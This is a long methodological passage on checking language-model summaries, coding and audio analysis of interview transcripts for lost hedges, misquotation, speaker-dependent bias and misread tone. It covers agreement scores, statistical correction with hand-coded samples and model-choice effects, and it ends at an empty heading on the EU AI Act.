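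**Certainty** is easier to compare one statement at a time. A judge reads the speaker's "It was shut. Well, it was usually shut" beside the summary's "the back door was locked", rates which sounds surer on the five-point scale, then rates the pair again in reverse order. If the judge finds the summary clearly surer (+2) the first time and slightly surer (+1) the second, the score is +1. The change from "shut" to "locked" is a factual error, which the team should record separately. The comparison can't be completely blind, because speech is usually easy to tell from a summary, but removing the labels and mixing in some human-written summaries should reduce the bias.

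The team also needs to check things the narrator had only heard, and flat statements, in case the summary has added an "allegedly". *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a ready-made checklist for missing hedges, speculation presented as fact, and whether a claim still has its original source. A summary that turns "My cousin told me he had the key" into "He had the key" fails the last check.

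*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a study of clinical summaries, usefully separates whether a summary keeps a statement from how the uncertainty changes in the statements it keeps. Suppose a team selects 40 hedged statements and finds 25 of them in the summaries. Ten are as uncertain as before, 12 have become definite, and 3 are more doubtful. The summaries have kept 62.5% of the statements and turned 48% of those into definite claims. Dividing the 12 by all 40 would give 30%, but a summariser could then improve its score by leaving out more of what the narrator said.

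Software can do most of the **quotation check**. It searches the transcript for each quotation, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and lists those it can't find. Here it would flag "my second family", because the narrator said, "They're like a second family, some of them," and the model removed "like" and "some of them". Ronaghi and colleagues ran a script of this kind on their interviews. They also required a quotation for every point, which reduced invented content.

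A quotation can match the transcript exactly and still mislead. "I think he locked" appears word for word in the factory transcript, but the narrator's next word is "no". A matching quotation might also be the interviewer's words. So a person should read each important quotation with the lines around it, which the software can display.

Ronaghi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's output with manual coding of six interviews on four topics. Even when the model and the researcher had chosen the same quotations, the model often overgeneralised, treating one person's remark as true of the whole health centre. The team thought the two analyses differed about as much as two researchers' analyses would, though this was a judgement based on a small sample. In the full study, the researchers used the model's statements mainly to find quotations and often went back to the transcripts.

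The **date of the fire** in the summary is a different kind of error. The narrator said it happened just before Christmas, when everyone was waiting for a bonus that never came. The fire brigade's record dates it to 3 November. By calling it "the November fire", the summary gets the date right but misreports her account. She may have made a slip, or the unpaid bonus and the fire may have become one grievance in her memory, much as the workers in Terni moved a killing to the year of the layoffs. A model can get the official date from the interviewer's questions or, if the event is famous, from its training.

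To find silent corrections, the team lists statements that conflict with independent records, after checking the recording for mishearings. For each statement, it notes whether the summary keeps it, corrects it openly, corrects it silently or leaves it out. An open correction gives readers both dates, as in "She places the fire just before Christmas (3 November in the official record)." If the interviews contain few known errors, the team can change well-known dates in copies of the transcripts and see whether the model changes them back.

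### Using a second model as the checker

These tests take hours per interview. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when another model does them instead. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored them all, and trained people rated a sample of 60, with three ratings for each.

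The judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations full marks for coherence, so that score was useless for finding the bad ones. When scoring faithfulness, it tended to reward literal wording. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," which a model interpreted as astonishment. The human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because the speaker hadn't explicitly stated astonishment. Another excerpt was "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay." The judge gave full marks to the interpretation that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator, but the human raters gave it 2.22.

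The judge did better at comparing whole models. Both the judge and the human raters put Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom two, although Gemini's answers often stopped mid-sentence, an easy fault to spot. People preferred GPT-5.1, which the judge ranked third. With only five models, the moderate correlation between the two rankings (0.60) could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues recommend using a model judge to eliminate weak candidates and leaving the final choice to people.

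A newer judge might do better, but the question it is asked probably matters too. GPT-5.4-mini compared reasonably well with human judges when Belem and colleagues asked it which of two sentences was surer. "Is this interpretation faithful?" is a much vaguer question. A team could therefore give a model a list of episodes made by a person and ask about each one separately, for example whether the summary mentions that the narrator lost hold of her cousin's hand. Having the model write the list as well would be riskier, because it might miss the same episodes as the summariser.

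Before relying on the judge, the team should run it on summaries that people have already checked. If those people found 30 lost hedges and the judge flags 24 of them, it misses a fifth. The team should also keep reading a random sample of the summaries the judge passes, because reading only the flagged ones would not reveal what it misses.

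## Comparing a model's coding with human coding and correcting its errors

A bad total is harder to spot than a bad summary, which someone who knows the interview can object to. "Eleven of forty survivors described locked exits" looks the same whether the coding was careful or careless. Researchers who use a language model for coding therefore often have people code some of the same interviews, then report how often the model and the people agreed. This check is sensible, but agreement can be high even when the errors fall mostly on one group of speakers. If the study compares groups, those errors can create a false finding or hide a real one.

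### The Rohingya interviews

Much of the concern about this comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). The paper uses 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and with Bangladeshis living nearby. Interviewers asked parents about their hopes for their eldest child. Each interview had about 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words.

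Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely, drew up a list of codes and applied it to 789 interviews by hand. The comparison with language models used 19 of these codes. Some recorded ambitions, meaning concrete goals such as becoming a doctor. Others recorded religious or secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity. The rest covered what parents could do about these hopes, including whether they had the money or relied on God.

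Ashwin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each code, they gave the model detailed instructions and four worked examples, and required it to explain its reasoning before answering. The model then judged each question-and-answer pair separately. The models read machine translations into English, so some of their errors may have come from the translation.

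The alternative was to train a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' decisions. Each classifier turns an answer into numbers, for example by counting its words, and learns which patterns go with the code. The researchers kept 200 hand-coded interviews out of training as a test. The classifiers were right 96.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 90.9%, and the two Llama models about 85%.

Those percentages overstate everyone's performance because most codes were rare. A program that never applied a code found in 3% of answers would be 97% accurate on that code. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's uses of a code that are correct, and recall (R), the share of true cases that the model finds.

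F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that never applies the code has a recall of zero, so its 97% does not raise its score. By this score, the small classifiers beat all three language models on 18 of the 19 codes.

The language models applied most codes too often, and they exaggerated some more than others, which can distort comparisons between codes. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 found them about 3 times as often. Anyone relying on GPT-3.5's codes would have greatly underestimated religion's part in these parents' hopes.

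Ashwin and colleagues also tested whether the errors depended on who was speaking. The test starts by subtracting the human code from the model's code, so that a false positive counts as +1, a miss as −1 and agreement as 0. A regression then estimates how this error varies with the speaker's characteristics:

error = *a* + *b*₁ × refugee + *b*₂ × gender + *b*₃ × education + …

The constant *a* captures any tendency to over-apply the code to everybody. If the remaining errors are unrelated to the speakers, all the *b*s should be close to zero. An F statistic (unrelated to F1) tests whether the *b*s together explain more of the errors than chance would.

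For the small classifiers, the test found a problem with one code out of 19, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. For the language models, it found strong evidence of a problem with many codes. In the sociologists' coding, for example, refugees expressed low educational ambition significantly more often than their hosts did. In GPT-3.5's coding, the difference was reversed and wasn't significant. GPT-3.5's coding also had parents expressing low ambitions significantly more often for sons than for daughters, which the hand-coded interviews didn't support.

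Ashwin and colleagues conclude that a project should probably train small classifiers instead of using a language model. A project needs a good set of hand-coded interviews to tell whether a language model is biased, and it can use those same interviews to train a classifier. The argument is persuasive for a project with several hundred hand-coded interviews but weaker for one with fifty, where a rare code might occur only twice and a classifier would have almost nothing to learn from. Small classifiers can also make errors that depend on the speaker, so they need the same regression test.

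The version published in 2025 also covers Llama 3 and keeps the main finding, but slightly softens the advice to train on human codes, from "probably preferable" in 2023 to "may be preferable". Ashwin and colleagues suspected in 2023 that these limitations would persist as models improved. Since then, models' coding has come to match human coding much more closely, but there is less evidence about whether the remaining errors still depend on the speaker.

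### What agreement scores say about newer models

Two coders will agree on some interviews by luck. Suppose each applies a code to a tenth of the interviews at random. They will both say yes to 1% and both say no to 81%, and so agree on 82% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

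Coders who agree on 90% of these interviews have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha similarly corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two coders. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative.

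Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, report a kappa of 0.71 between human coders and Muse, a coding system built at the RAND Corporation, for codes with clear definitions. They collected eleven datasets but used one only to test how well Muse proposes codes. Of the other ten, two consist of research interviews, 41 in all, and the researchers rated the quality of those datasets at 5 and 4 out of 10. A third contains transcripts from genocide tribunals, with a single code. Most of the rest are tweets, news reports, abstracts and online discussions. The result is encouraging for coding in general but provides little evidence of how well Muse codes long interviews.

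Models can also agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other, even when that agreement is low. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no code from each of 14 political science studies. All three, who were doctoral students, coded 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 models coded the same texts. In the seven studies where the humans agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the humans' average was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also tended to disagree over the same texts. For one study, they rewrote the coding instructions to be clearer, which raised the humans' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 and improved the scores of most of the recent models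 too.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that a disagreement with a human coder therefore shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. They are right that some texts have no single correct code. But the human coders had no training or practice with these codes, so a trained team would probably set a higher standard. The texts were also political documents, not interviews.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the Rohingya study. It compares 46 model configurations on 150 invented answers from refugees about needs that aid in their camp hadn't met. Two experienced coders chose each answer's main need, agreeing with an alpha of 0.938, and a third person settled their disagreements. Against that standard, 32 of the configurations reached 0.80, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922.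 Settings that let a model reason before answering made a large difference, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, from 0.651 to 0.838.

The remaining errors were concentrated in particular subjects. The researchers examined 14 of the best configurations more closely and found that 13 made disproportionately many errors on physical safety and 11 on income. Six often missed discrimination and instead coded the service that the person had been refused. A refugee turned away from a clinic because of her ethnicity would then be counted as needing medical treatment. An aid agency could respond by sending the clinic more medicine without addressing the discrimination that kept her out.

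Marston and colleagues used a language model to write the answers so that they could avoid using real refugees' testimony, but real speech is probably harder to code. Three of the six researchers work for the organisation behind KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that offers AI coding. Marston and colleagues didn't test whether errors depended on the speaker, so their study shows that models have improved since GPT-3.5 but not whether the problem in the Rohingya interviews has gone away.

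Coding that requires more interpretation is harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 12 people in China to study which three of ten basic values, such as security or tradition, mattered most to each person. Agreement among six experts was low (alpha = 0.389). The best of four open models, Qwen3, came close to the experts in picking the top three values, though it was worse at ranking them.

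The researchers then checked whether models were unsure about the same values as the experts. They measured a model's uncertainty by how much its answers changed across differently worded prompts, and the experts' uncertainty by how much they disagreed with one another. Even for Qwen3, the correlation was moderate (0.457). Qwen3 and Llama also varied less across prompts than the experts did among themselves, so either model could give a stable answer where experts would disagree. All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. The study covered only 12 interviews and no leading commercial models, so its results are best read as a warning against using a model's consistency to measure how clear an interview is.

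In all these studies, people had supplied the list of codes. Having a model create the codes is riskier. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes an automated system that proposed about 3,000 codes on average for interviews with survivors of firearm violence, too many to use. A second step grouped them into fewer than 100, but the grouped codes were more often fabricated, misleading or stereotyped.

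### How a good average hides a false difference

A single score for a whole list of codes can hide one that the model applies badly. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, had a Llama model sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. When the model labelled a report as a government attack on civilians, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 46% of the reports of such attacks. A historian who used its counts would find about half as many attacks as the news reports described. Calculating precision and recall for each code would reveal the undercount.

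Scoring each code separately can still miss errors that depend on the speaker. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. On average, the models labelled the African American English version as angry 15 percentage points more often. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, but it was statistically significant in only 9. Swapping a typically white name for a typically Black one had much smaller effects, mostly of a few points.

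The texts were constructed, and their African American English may be denser in dialect features than most speech. Still, a researcher who used one of these models to compare anger in interviews with Black and white narrators might find a difference that came from the dialect. Törnberg's method is also an easy check because it needs no hand coding. A team can change the names in copies of its transcripts, run the model again and see whether any codes change.

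An invented example shows how ordinary such an error can look. A model codes 1,000 interviews, 500 from each of two groups, for whether the narrator expresses a certain aspiration. In both groups, 30% of narrators express it, and the model finds 80% of them. But it also wrongly applies the code to 5% of the other narrators in group A and 15% of those in group B, perhaps because a polite phrase common in group B resembles the aspiration. The expected results are below.

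| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrators who express the aspiration | 150 | 150 |
| True cases the model finds | 120 | 120 |
| False positives | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| Share the model reports | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 83.5% |

The model's codes show a gap of 7 points between two identical groups. With an ordinary significance test, which assumes the codes are correct, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points. The gap is 2.4 times its standard error, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the researcher would publish it as a real difference.

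The overall scores look good. Accuracy is 87%, precision is 77% (240 out of 310) and recall is 80%, so F1 is 0.79. Chance agreement is 57.6%, which makes kappa 0.69, almost the same as the Muse result. Like the positivity bias in summaries, this error doesn't shrink as the collection grows. For this reason, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to consider random and systematic error separately, alongside their agreement scores.

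Calculating the scores for each group would help, since accuracy is 7 points lower in group B. But the comparison could be wrong even if accuracy were equal. If the model missed a code in 10% of one group's interviews and wrongly applied it in 10% of the other's, accuracy would be 90% in both, but the reported gap would be off by 20 points. The gap is correct only if the misses and false positives together change each group's rate by the same amount.

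In this example, the regression test with group as the only characteristic would give a coefficient of 7 points, the size of the false gap. A real project should include in the regression every characteristic it plans to compare, as well as interview length. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), wrongly coded transcripts were longer on average than correctly coded ones under all eight conditions tested. If one group talks for longer, length alone could produce a difference in errors between groups.

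### Correcting the total with a hand-coded sample

Hand-coded interviews can also repair the total. Call the human code for an interview *h* and the model's code *m*, each 1 if the narrator expresses the aspiration and 0 if not. For every interview, it is trivially true that

*h* = *m* + (*h* − *m*)

The same holds for averages, so the human average for a whole collection equals the model's average plus the average difference between them. The model's average is known, because the model has coded everything. Only the average difference is missing, and a random sample of hand-coded interviews can estimate it:

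corrected share = average of *m* over all interviews + average of (*h* − *m*) over the hand-coded sample

In group A, the model misses 6% of all interviews (+1 each) and wrongly codes 3.5% (−1 each), so the average difference is +2.5 points. In group B, it misses 6% and wrongly codes 10.5%, so the average difference is −4.5 points. Both corrected shares are 30% (27.5 + 2.5 and 34.5 − 4.5), so the gap between the groups disappears.

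If the sample is random within each group, the corrected share will on average equal the share human coders would find, no matter how many errors the model makes or what kind. The coders shouldn't see the model's codes before assigning their own, and the sample shouldn't include interviews the team used to tune the prompt.

A sample gives the average difference only approximately, and the uncertainty is larger than many people would guess. The variance of (*h* − *m*) is the share of interviews with an error minus the square of the average difference:

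- Group A: 0.06 + 0.035 − 0.025² = 0.094
- Group B: 0.06 + 0.105 − 0.045² = 0.163

With *n* hand-coded interviews per group, the correction alone gives the gap a standard error of

√((0.094 + 0.163) / *n*)

For *n* = 100, this is 0.051, or about 5 points. The corrected gap would be near zero, but its margin of about 10 points either way would still include the false gap of 7. Two hundred hand-coded interviews therefore couldn't reliably distinguish this model from an unbiased one.

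An error of 7 points exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if the standard error is below 3.57 points, which takes about 200 hand-coded interviews per group. Even then, the test would detect the error only about half the time, because the sample's estimate is as likely to fall below 7 as above it. An 80% chance of detection takes about 410 per group. These figures assume that the interviews are a sample from a much larger population. If the team only wants to describe these 1,000 interviews, hand-coding 200 of the 500 in each group already removes a good part of the uncertainty, and about 145 per group would be enough to reach the 1.96 threshold.

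With 100 hand-coded interviews per group and no model, the standard error of the gap would be 6.5 points. Adding the model's codes for all 1,000 interviews and correcting them reduces it to 5.4, about the same as hand-coding another 45 interviews in each group. A better model would reduce the standard error further.

For rare codes, using a model can make the estimate less precise. Suppose that 4% of narrators express an aspiration, and the model again finds 80% of them but wrongly applies the code to 5% of the others. The human codes have a variance of 0.038, while the differences between the model's codes and the human codes have a variance of 0.054. The corrected share would then be less precise than an estimate from the hand-coded sample alone, so the team should ignore the model for that code. GPT-3.5 over-applied rare codes in this way in the Rohingya interviews.

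Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference, a name that Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. It extends to other quantities, such as regression coefficients, and gives them confidence intervals that allow for the model's errors. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to each interview. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, describe how it combines the two sets of codes into corrected values for use in later analysis. If π is an interview's chance of being in the hand-coded sample, a simple version gives each hand-coded interview the value

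*m* + (*h* − *m*) / π

and leaves every other interview with its *m*. With one interview in five hand-coded, a case that the model missed becomes 0 + 1/0.2, or 5, and a false positive becomes 1 − 1/0.2, or −4. Those values make no sense for a single interview. But each hand-coded interview has to stand for five, and the average of all the values is the corrected share.

This version is useful because π can vary between interviews. A team can hand-code half the interviews from a small group and a twentieth of those from a large one, as long as it knows each interview's chance of selection and no chance is zero. A team that hand-codes whichever interviews look interesting can't use this version.

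### When the choice of model decides the finding

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. The term comes from "p-hacking", trying different analyses until one is statistically significant, but LLM hacking can be unintentional. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published research with 18 models and several prompts each. They then compared the conclusions drawn from the models' codes with those drawn from human codes for 2,361 hypotheses, most of them as simple as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing statements than another's.

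GPT-4o did best. When the human codes showed no significant difference, its codes showed one 26% of the time. When the human codes did show a difference, its codes failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The study averages the two situations, for an overall risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% from assigning codes at random.

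A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Even when the choice was restricted to the seven best models, a false positive was possible for about 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Readers of a paper that reported only the chosen combination would see nothing unusual.

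General advice about prompts offered little protection. A prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Rewording a prompt could still flip an individual conclusion, but nobody could have known beforehand which wording was right. High agreement didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. On one task, labels with a weighted F1 of 96% still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

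The 31% figure probably overstates the risk for a project starting now. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and most of the texts are tweets, news and manifestos. The study also counts a conclusion as wrong if the human codes give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's codes give 0.06, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it. Larger models brought diminishing returns, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 percentage points.

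Baumann and colleagues also tested the corrections. Mixing human and model codes without correction gave false positives in 30–38% of cases. A method related to design-based supervised learning, which estimates how much weight to give the model's codes, reduced this to about the intended 5% with only 100 human-coded texts. But corrected analyses missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. This fits the worked example, where a margin of 10 points either way hides most differences worth studying. Using 1,000 human-coded texts and no model had the lowest overall risk of error on average, about 20%.

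A team can avoid most of the temptation to pick a model and prompt for the results they give by choosing them on one set of hand-coded interviews and recording the choice before comparing any groups. It can then run two or three other reasonable combinations and report all the results. If a difference between refugees and hosts appears with one model but not another, the team should use the hand-coded sample to judge whether the difference is real. If the sample is too small for that, the team doesn't have enough evidence to claim a difference.

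### What the correction takes for granted

The correction moves the model's total towards the total that the human coders would have produced. If the coders share the model's mistake, *h* − *m* is zero and nothing changes. For example, if they also hear African American English as angrier, the model's false gap remains. It also matters who does the coding. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual people on three datasets. On two, the error rate was about the same for every group. On the third, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23–30% of the time, so the correction would depend on which group's labels it used.

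Written instructions alone don't ensure that coders agree. Tai and Li cite a codebook for politicians' statements with which trained coders reached an alpha of 0.78, while outsiders who had only the document reached about 0.43. Part of the method was evidently in the coders' training and discussions. When a model and a coder disagree, Tai and Li recommend going back to the text and the written rule. Either the model or the coder may have broken a clear rule, or the rule may be vague. Sometimes the disagreement raises a question the researchers never settled, such as whether "God willing, she'll be a teacher" expresses an ambition or a reliance on God. They then fix vague rules and test the new wording on fresh texts.

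Some passages will stay ambiguous, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for these. If 130 of 500 narrators clearly express an aspiration and another 40 might, the share is between 26%, counting none of the 40, and 34%, counting them all. Any difference between groups that is smaller than that range depends on how the coders read the doubtful cases. (Researchers who think that interpretation can't be reduced to labels at all will object to the range as well.)

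The correction also can't recover what the transcript has lost. If the recogniser had turned the factory narrator's "didn't see" into "did see", a model and a sociologist reading the transcript would both code her as an eyewitness. Because they agreed, her interview would add nothing to the correction. If the hand-coders listen to the recordings instead, *h* will reflect what she said, and the corrected total will allow for mishearings as well as the model's errors. Her interview will still have the wrong code unless it is in the sample and someone changes it.

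## Deciding whether a model should listen to the recording

If a transcript leaves out tone and pauses, an analyst can give a model the recording instead. Several companies now sell models that accept sound or video. Whether this helps depends on how much the model relies on the voice and on what the analyst asks it to report.

### How a model takes in a voice

A digital recording of speech is a list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. In an audio language model, an encoder (often Whisper's) turns each fraction of a second into numbers that describe the sound. A connecting layer converts these numbers into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model processes them together with the user's written question. Because the model works from the sound rather than a transcript, the tone of "It was shut" can in principle affect the answer.

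An emotion classifier gives a probability for each emotion on a fixed list. Developers train it on recordings with emotion labels, often of actors saying a neutral sentence in an angry or sad voice. It can't indicate whether the factory narrator sounds unsure about the door unless "unsure" is on the list. A general audio model can answer that question in full sentences, but it may base the answer on her words alone.

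Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, tested how well three audio models retain a speaker's tone. They trained simple classifiers to identify the tone, one of five emotions, from each model's internal values. These were right about 75% of the time just after the encoder but only 59–67% of the time in the language model's last layer, so some of the information about tone had faded by the time the model wrote its answer. Classifiers for whether the words were positive, neutral or negative exceeded 85% accuracy in the deeper layers.

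### What the hesitancy study found

The best evidence on hesitation comes from the BAH corpus, the video answers Kumar and colleagues used when they searched Whisper's timestamps for deleted "um"s. González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected it in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*. People across Canada filmed themselves answering seven questions, including one about something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing. Three experts shared the labelling.

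Studies of this corpus report macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for finding the hesitant videos and one for finding the others:

macro-F1 = (F1 for "hesitant" + F1 for "not hesitant") / 2

A program can't get a high macro-F1 by always giving the same answer, because macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each answer. Of the 525 test videos, 318 are hesitant and 207 are not. A program that always answers "not hesitant" gets an F1 of 0.566 for that answer and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.283.

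| System | What it uses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model not trained for this task | Video without sound | 0.283 |
| Organisers' trained baseline | Face, voice and words | 0.590 |
| The untrained model, with a transcript | Video and words | 0.634 |
| Kumar and colleagues' language model | Words | 0.721 |
| Kumar and colleagues' full system | Face, voice and words | 0.731 |

The untrained model scored 0.283, the same as always answering "not hesitant", which is probably what it did. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task is. The model's score of 0.634 is also fragile, because it fell to 0.39 when the definition of ambivalence was reworded and the transcript stayed the same.

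The full system beat the language model by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error on its score (0.693 to 0.770), so adding the voice and face made no clear difference. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) reports a score of 0.702 for another way of combining words and voice.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the channels by average precision, the ranking score they used for the timestamp gaps. Guessing scores 0.61. A simple classifier using eleven markers, such as the rates of hedges, "but"s, negations and repeated words, scored 0.800, nearly as high as the 0.811 for a language model's representation of the words. The best representation of the voice scored 0.764, and those of the face scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The gap was narrower with more fully trained models, which scored 0.873 for words,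 0.838 for video and 0.816 for voice.

This counts against the claim that people express feeling mainly through the voice, but doesn't refute it. The participants were answering direct questions about their mixed feelings, so they tended to put them into words. The experts also considered those words, along with the voice, face and body, when they assigned the labels. A witness who is reluctant to accuse her foreman has more reason to keep her hesitation out of her words. 778 training videos may also be too few for a program to learn subtle vocal cues.

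The result is still a good reason for a project on a budget to start with the words. Anyone can check a count of hedges against the transcript. The eleven markers also did well on Whisper transcripts that contained hardly any fillers, so they might do better on verbatim ones.

### Do audio models use the tone?

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five audio models with multiple-choice questions about clips averaging 3.5 seconds. In some clips, actors said neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the emotion in 34.9% of these clips, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding the transcript raised its score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral words drew it towards the answer "neutral". For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words,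 no model exceeded 22.7%.

In sarcastic speech, the tone of voice contradicts the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6% at identifying emotions in sarcastic clips when given both the audio and the transcript, barely more than the 39.0% it would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion.

Chen, Ho and colleagues used synthetic speech to create such conflicts, then had models label the tone and the words separately. When a sad voice said something positive, such as "I am fine", no model got both labels right more than 2% of the time. The models did better when an angry voice said something positive, with the best reaching 44%. Further training on similar clips raised the three open models' scores across the whole test from 21–32% to 67–68%, so better training can fix some of the problem. But on recordings from other collections, two of these models improved only slightly at recognising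 tone and the third got worse.

People also struggled to identify the emotions in the synthetic voices. When three listeners judged 150 of the clips, their majority choice matched the intended emotion only 64.6% of the time.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, kept the words fixed and changed only the voice. A model received one recording and two possible replies, and chose the reply that it judged to suit the speaker's tone. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2%, or 65.3% when the prompt told it to pay attention to emotion. Seven student listeners scored between 54% and 72%, so the best model did about as well as they did on single remarks.

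The gap between human listeners and models was much larger in longer conversations. The speaker became frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depended on which. Student listeners chose correctly about 90% of the time, while no model exceeded 54.5%. An oral history interview is closer to these conversations than to a single remark, because the listener needs to notice when the narrator's voice changes and what the narrator was talking about at the time.

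Giving the model a transcript as well as the recording can make its analysis worse. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, paired recordings with text that contradicted the voice, for example by describing a female speaker as male. Six models followed the text 78% of the time on average. The researchers examined one model internally and found that a simple classifier could still identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the sound, so the model had the information but didn't use it.

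A model can also follow the supplied text over the recording when the two differ in wording. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested this and found that Gemini followed the text in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%. If a transcript wrongly has the factory narrator saying "I did see him lock it", a model that receives both the transcript and the recording may confirm the error. A team that wants a second opinion on a transcript should therefore give the model only the recording.

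There is some contrary evidence. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy, found that newer models mostly used sound and words together, and that older audio models did this less well. The field is changing quickly, so a project team shouldn't assume that its model has the weaknesses of Gemini 2.5 or Qwen2-Audio.

### Labelling a feeling or pointing to a moment

A second objection is that even a model that makes full use of the voice may misinterpret it. Suppose it labels the narrator's four-second silence "reluctance, 83%". Silences, like the fast and slow passages that Portelli was cautious about, have no fixed meaning, and Gu and colleagues note that people sometimes pause just to plan a sentence or keep their turn. The label therefore replaces the silence missing from the transcript with a claim about her mind that nobody has established. The percentage makes the claim look like a measurement,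 but it mainly reflects how closely the sound resembles recordings that somebody else labelled.

A more modest use avoids most of this. The software can report "silence, 4.0 seconds, before 'Well, it was usually shut'" and link to that point in the recording. A person then listens and decides what the silence means, if anything. Finding pauses doesn't require an audio language model, since a voice activity detector can do it. A larger model might also mark changes in pitch or loudness, laughter, and whispering.

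Someone still has to choose what the software flags. When all three BAH experts marked the same small sample of videos, they agreed fairly well on which contained hesitancy (a kappa of 0.65) but less well on when it occurred (0.41). A list of "hesitant moments" is therefore less dependable than a list of silences over two seconds. But a fixed threshold will constantly flag slow talkers, so it is better to compare each narrator's pauses with their usual ones. The BAH experts did something similar when they were unsure, watching the same person's other videos. As with summaries that a model has checked, people should also review a random sample of the passages the software didn't flag.

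Emotion labels are riskiest for people unlike those in the training recordings. The BAH participants all lived in Canada and nearly all spoke English. In some communities, a long silence before answering is ordinary politeness. A person with aphasia may pause because of a stroke, and in an interpreted interview the pause may be the interpreter's. Survivors of violence may describe it in a flat voice or with a laugh, and neither shows how much it affected them. None of the tests of tone described here compared cultures or used survivors' testimony, so there is no good basis for trusting emotion labels on such interviews.

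The most dangerous label is "deceptive". Kumar and colleagues point out that researchers on lie detection look for a mismatch between what people say and how they say it. Systems for recognising ambivalence use the same mismatch, so one measurement could count as mixed feelings in a health app and as lying in a police station. The factory narrator hesitates because she is withdrawing an accusation she can't support. A lie detector that counted her hesitation as a sign of lying would score her as less truthful than a witness who accused the foreman without pausing.

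### What the EU's AI Act says

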